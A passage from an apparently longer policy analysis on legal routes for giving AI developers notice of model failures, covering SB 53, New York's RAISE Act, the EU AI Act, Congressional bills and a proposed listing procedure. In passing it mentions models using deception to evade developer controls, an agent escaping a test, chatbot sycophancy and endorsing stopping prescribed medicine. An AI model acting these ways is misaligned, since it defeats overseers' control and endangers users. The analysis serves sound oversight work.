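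The main weakness of this route is that each state decides for itself. A developer could bring a failure below one state's limit and still exceed a neighboring state's, and a ruling in Iowa does not bind a court in Arizona.

### Incident reports as proof of knowledge

A company that has reported an incident to a regulator can hardly deny later that it knew about it. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring developers of the most powerful models to make such reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect a year later. IAPP's *The new frontier* explains that the RAISE Act originally differed a good deal from SB 53, but an amendment signed in March 2026 brought the two into line.

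California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both cover models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" that developers must report: harm from stolen or altered model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that causes harm, and a model using deception to evade its developer's controls in a way that shows increased risk. A catastrophic risk must threaten at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

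Most of the documented failure modes fall outside these definitions. A developer would not have to report a teenager's suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot, or a chatbot's false accusation of murder. An agent's escape from a test might not count either if it harmed nobody, unless the agent had deceived its developer to get out.

New York's RAISE Act has a stricter trigger for reporting incidents than SB 53. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from when it discovers an incident. The RAISE Act gives it 72 hours from when it learns facts that would support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so the developer's lawyers can't gain time by delaying a conclusion.

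| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act, largest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Deadline if there is imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate rule |
| Does one chatbot user's suicide count? | Generally no | Generally no | Yes, if the model contributed to it |
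| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American reports will do little to inform anyone else, including rival developers whose models may share the same faults. SB 53 exempts the reports from public-records requests, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, and the state publishes only an anonymized annual summary. The exemption alone does not stop an injured person from asking a court to order the developer to hand over its copy.

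Both laws also let members of the public report incidents. This could give outside researchers an official channel, but neither law appears to require the developer to respond.

### Europe's reports and expert alerts

The EU AI Act counts a single death, or serious harm to one person's health, as a serious incident. Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk must report such incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. The law presumes systemic risk when a model's training uses more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. The code of practice, which most large developers have signed, requires them to report a death within 10 days.

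The Act has a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. This duty was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, in most cases to as late as December 2027. An ordinary chatbot is usually not a high-risk system, so the duties on models matter more here.

A scientific panel of independent experts can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert", with facts and reasons, if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The Commission may then demand documents and evaluate the model. If it finds a serious and substantiated concern, it may request that the developer reduce the risk or withdraw the model. It can fine a developer that fails to comply. It can also accept the developer's own commitments and make them binding.

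This is the nearest existing law to an official procedure for AI failure modes. However, the Commission doesn't have to act on an alert, and a failure must be widespread or severe enough to threaten the EU as a whole. A false story about one Norwegian could not meet that standard, though faulty medical advice from a chatbot used by tens of millions of Europeans could.

### Bills in Congress

No bill combines a list of AI failures with dates for correcting them. The closest thing to a list is in the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, which U.S. Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026. Under the bill, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would run a public database of AI incidents, give reports of the same incident a single identifier, and look for the cause. NIST would have to consult the developer before publishing information about a safety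 incident.

Warner's bill would also have officials add AI security flaws to the CVE system, which gives software flaws standard numbers. It defines such a flaw as a weakness that someone else could exploit, so hidden instructions would qualify but sycophancy would not. The bill sets no deadline for developers to fix the flaws described in the database. It does include a notice-and-cure period for developers that release a powerful model without first giving the National Security Agency access. They would have seven days after a notice to withdraw the model and provide that access.

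The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, has deadlines and hearings but no list. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it in July 2026 with Republican and Democratic cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the Secretary of Commerce could restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, normally after notice and a chance to fix the problem. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90. The developer could demand a hearing where the Secretary would have to justify the order.

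The U.S. House of Representatives' *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026) would require the very largest developers to hire licensed auditors. An auditor could lose its license if a model it had verified proved too dangerous, unless it could show that it had identified the weakness in a report and recommended adequate corrections that the developer failed to make. Auditors would thus have a strong reason to report weaknesses in writing, and each report would give the developer notice of fact.

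Senators have discussed a broader duty that would require AI companies to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, as Rozen (2026) reported in September in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. The commerce secretary could ask for proof that companies were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Such a duty would make documented dangers legally important, but as described it would not cover everyday failures.

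The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let injured people, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General sue in federal court over unsafe design or inadequate warnings. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, it would displace state law only where the two conflict. A formal notice of a failure mode would be useful evidence in such a case, as it already is under state law, but the bill has no procedure for issuing one. The bill had not left committee by late August 2026, when PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still listed it as introduced.

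Other proposals are narrower or less developed:

- Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill on hacking by AI agents, which would make both operators and developers liable under civil and criminal law, as Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) observed that Hawley's position put him at odds with much of his party and the White House.
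- A House Democrat released a draft in October that would make it easier to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.
- Senator Jerry Moran has proposed a separate bill on incident reporting. PYMNTS reports that he thinks it could pass more easily alone.

None of these bills appears to have become law.

### Outside evaluations under the White House accord

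In the White House accord of September 2026, Anthropic and other AI developers promised to work with outside evaluators. The commitments are voluntary.

An evaluator's finding would give the company actual knowledge of a failure, but whether anyone else learned of it would depend on what the evaluator published. A company's public promise to allow an outside evaluation may also be more enforceable than it looks, because if the company never allows one, it could face a claim that it deceived the public.

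| Route | Who gives notice | What a regulator must prove | Whom it binds | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC penalty offense | FTC | A litigated order against the same practice, and actual knowledge | Anyone who knows of the finding | No order covers a failure mode |
| State consumer protection law | Attorney general; in some states, a customer | An unfair or deceptive practice, and sometimes willfulness | Companies doing business in the state | Standards differ between states |
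| State incident reporting | The developer, by reporting | A missing, late or false report | Developers of the largest models | Most chatbot harms do not count |
| EU AI Act | The developer or the expert panel | A breach of duty or a serious systemic concern | Developers of the largest models offered in the EU | The Commission need not act on an alert |
| New US statute | An agency that keeps a list | A failure above the limit after the deadline | Developers of products that fit the listing | Congress has not passed one |
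| White House accord | An outside evaluator | Nothing, unless a broken promise misled people | Companies that signed | It is voluntary |

### A workable procedure

A federal statute could join these parts together in six steps.

1. **Evidence.** Anyone could report a failure mode, but the agency would list it only after its own testers had reproduced it and confirmed that it met the five requirements for an adequate notice. The measured rate would have to exceed the limit even at the low end of the margin of error.
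2. **Contest.** The developer would see the evidence and have 15 working days to dispute the definition, the test, the rate or the limit. Reviewers who had not run the test would decide within 30 days, and the developer could appeal to a court.
3. **Deadline.** The developer would have 3 days to deal with a failure that could soon kill someone and that it could easily block, and up to 60 days for one that required retraining.
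4. **Response.** The developer would fix the failure, limit it or justify it.
5. **Retest.** The agency would test again with conversations the developer had never seen.
6. **Expiry.** A listing would lapse after two years without a failed retest.

Many AI failures have no complete fix, so at the fourth step the developer needs a choice between limiting the harm and justifying the failure. It could limit the harm by restoring an older version, turning off a feature for minors or warning users when the danger arises. To justify the failure, it would have to explain publicly why no known measure would bring the rate below the limit and why the product's benefits outweigh the harm. The FRONTIER Act uses a similar balance of benefits and risks. To keep every developer from choosing to justify, a justification should last no more than six months and carry little weight if a rival's comparable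 product already meets the limit.

The retest has to allow for chance. Suppose the limit is a failure rate of 4%, or 40 failures in 1,000 conversations. If 53 or more failures meant failing the retest, a model with a true rate of exactly 4% would fail by chance about once in 40 retests, and a model with a true rate of 8% would fail almost every time.

A listing should affect other developers too. The agency would send each of them the definition and the test, giving them actual knowledge of the hazard, and they would have 60 days to check their products. No developer would face a penalty until its own product had failed and its own deadline had passed.

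Penalties should be charged per day of violation, because charging per user can make the total anything from trivial to impossibly large. A federal court should impose them, to avoid the constitutional problem that undid the FTC's order against Intuit.

The statute must not discourage developers from testing their products. A developer that reports its own failure should get the normal time to respond without a fine. A developer that has met every deadline should get a presumption against punitive damages, though it would still owe compensation to anyone its product injured.

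Expiry keeps old findings from outliving their usefulness, as the FTC's orders from the 1940s arguably have. But a listing should not lapse just because a system's version number changes. Otherwise an unrepaired fault could drop off the list, as happened with New York's pothole maps.

### Medication advice as a test case

Example AI's version 4.2 endorsed a plan to stop taking prescribed medicine in 12.4% of test conversations. An agency's testers repeat the test with 1,000 new conversations and find 118 failures, or 11.8%. The low end of the margin of error is 9.8%, well above a limit of 4%.

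Example AI objects that 250 of the conversations were about medicines that people can safely stop taking on their own, such as an occasional antacid. The reviewers agree and drop those conversations, which included 30 of the failures. That leaves 88 failures in 750 conversations, or 11.7%. Because of the company's objection, the agency lists the failure under a narrower and better definition.

The failure endangers life and a quick remedy exists, so the company has three days to limit it and 60 days to fix it. The company sends conversations about prescriptions to version 4.1, which failed about 3% of the time, and tells affected users what went wrong. On day 60 it releases version 4.3, which fails in 31 of 1,000 new conversations, low enough to pass. The testers also check that the new version still answers ordinary questions about medicines.

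Eight months later, version 5 fails 71 times. The company can dispute the new test, but it can't claim it didn't know about the danger. It gets 14 days to restore the old behavior and takes 34. If the maximum fine is $1 million a day, as in the FRONTIER Act for most violations, a court could fine the company up to $20 million for the extra 20 days.

Even without an appeal, the first cycle takes nearly four months from the draft notice to the fix, about as long as the FDA takes to send a warning letter. If a failure is dangerous, the agency should therefore be able to require a temporary limit while the reviewers decide. The limit should expire after a short period, like the FRONTIER Act's 45 days.

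### Fair warning

Companies are entitled to know what the law forbids before a court punishes them, so developers could fairly say that nobody can comply with a ban on "sycophancy". In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court refused to enforce an order requiring a laboratory to run a reasonable data security program, because the order didn't say what that meant. A listing with a definition, a test and a number is much clearer than a ban that only names the failure mode.

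The objection also has limits. Wyndham Hotels argued that the FTC had never told it what data security the law required. A federal appeals court rejected the argument in 2015, partly because hackers had broken into the company's systems three times. The judges thought Wyndham should have seen the problem by the second attack.

This objection applies more strongly to the AI LEAD Act than to a listing. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* notes that the Act would apply to lawsuits filed after it passed even if the harm came earlier, which raises concerns about fairness. A listing would lead to penalties only for what happened after its deadline.

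### Free speech

This is a harder objection, because telling a chatbot's developer which answers are unacceptable comes close to regulating speech by its content. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court reviewed the work of a Rhode Island commission that had sent distributors notices listing books it thought unsuitable for young people and reminding them that it could recommend prosecution. The Court held that this was informal censorship, with no judge to check it. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), it unanimously confirmed that officials may not use threats to make private companies suppress speech.

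Letters from attorneys general are more vulnerable to this argument than a statute that gives the developer a hearing and an appeal. The subject of the listing also matters. Neither breaking into a server nor sexual images of children are protected speech. A rule against encouraging a patient to stop taking insulin has a strong safety purpose, but a court might still examine it closely. A rule about which political or religious beliefs count as delusions would probably fail, and Congress should forbid such listings.

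In Garcia's case, Judge Conway said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. Higher courts have not settled the question. If they protect chatbot output as speech, requiring a warning becomes a more useful way to limit a failure, because courts generally give the government more room to require factual, uncontroversial disclosures than to forbid statements.

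### Section 230 immunity

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from being treated as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Notice doesn't remove the protection. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a man had repeatedly told AOL about false messages linking him to the Oklahoma City bombing, and a federal appeals court still held the company immune. If Section 230 covered chatbots, even a thoroughly documented warning might not help plaintiffs in many lawsuits.

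Section 230 probably doesn't cover most of what chatbots write, because the developer's own model composes the answer. It is more likely to protect a developer when a chatbot merely repeats a web page. Character Technologies did not rely on Section 230 in its first motion to dismiss Garcia v. Character Technologies. A statute that created a list of known failure modes could remove the doubt by stating that Section 230 is no defense to a missed deadline.

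### Federal pre-emption

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says the federal government has "actively opposed" state regulation of the most advanced models. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. A president's order can't override a state law, so the government needs a court ruling or an act of Congress to block one. In August 2026 it was still unclear whether the government would challenge the California, New York and Illinois laws, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*.

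In July the FTC proposed a policy statement on how the ban on deception applies to companies that market AI. Holland & Knight describes its subject as the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. Officials might cite the statement to argue that a state can't make a developer alter truthful answers. That argument would be weak against a rule on invented crimes or dangerous medical advice, and a policy statement does not bind a court.

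Congress is the larger threat to the state route. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding their own rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports, but it would preserve generally applicable laws and laws that protect minors, so Florida's consumer protection case could probably continue. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the draft that senators were negotiating in September would override state AI laws. What the attorneys general could still do would depend on whether the final text counted an old consumer protection statute as an AI law when a state used it against a chatbot.

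### Regulators' expertise

Government agencies have few people who can test a frontier model. The FTC (2026) told a Senate committee that it was still looking for staff with the skills to enforce the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and checking whether a website removed an image is much easier than measuring how often a chatbot reinforces a user's delusion.

However, the agency would only need to repeat a narrow test and judge whether the result was sound, not understand everything about a model. It could hire outside laboratories to help. NIST is better suited to this work than the FTC, which could handle enforcement. Britain's AISI has shown that a government body can recruit people who can do this kind of testing.

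Outside testers may not be independent, because many of the people who know how to test these models have worked for the companies that make them. The FRONTIER Act would require auditors to prove their independence and Congress's watchdog agency to report on them every year. An agency with a small staff should also start with a short list, because retesting ten failure modes every few months would put more pressure on developers than listing a thousand and never checking them.
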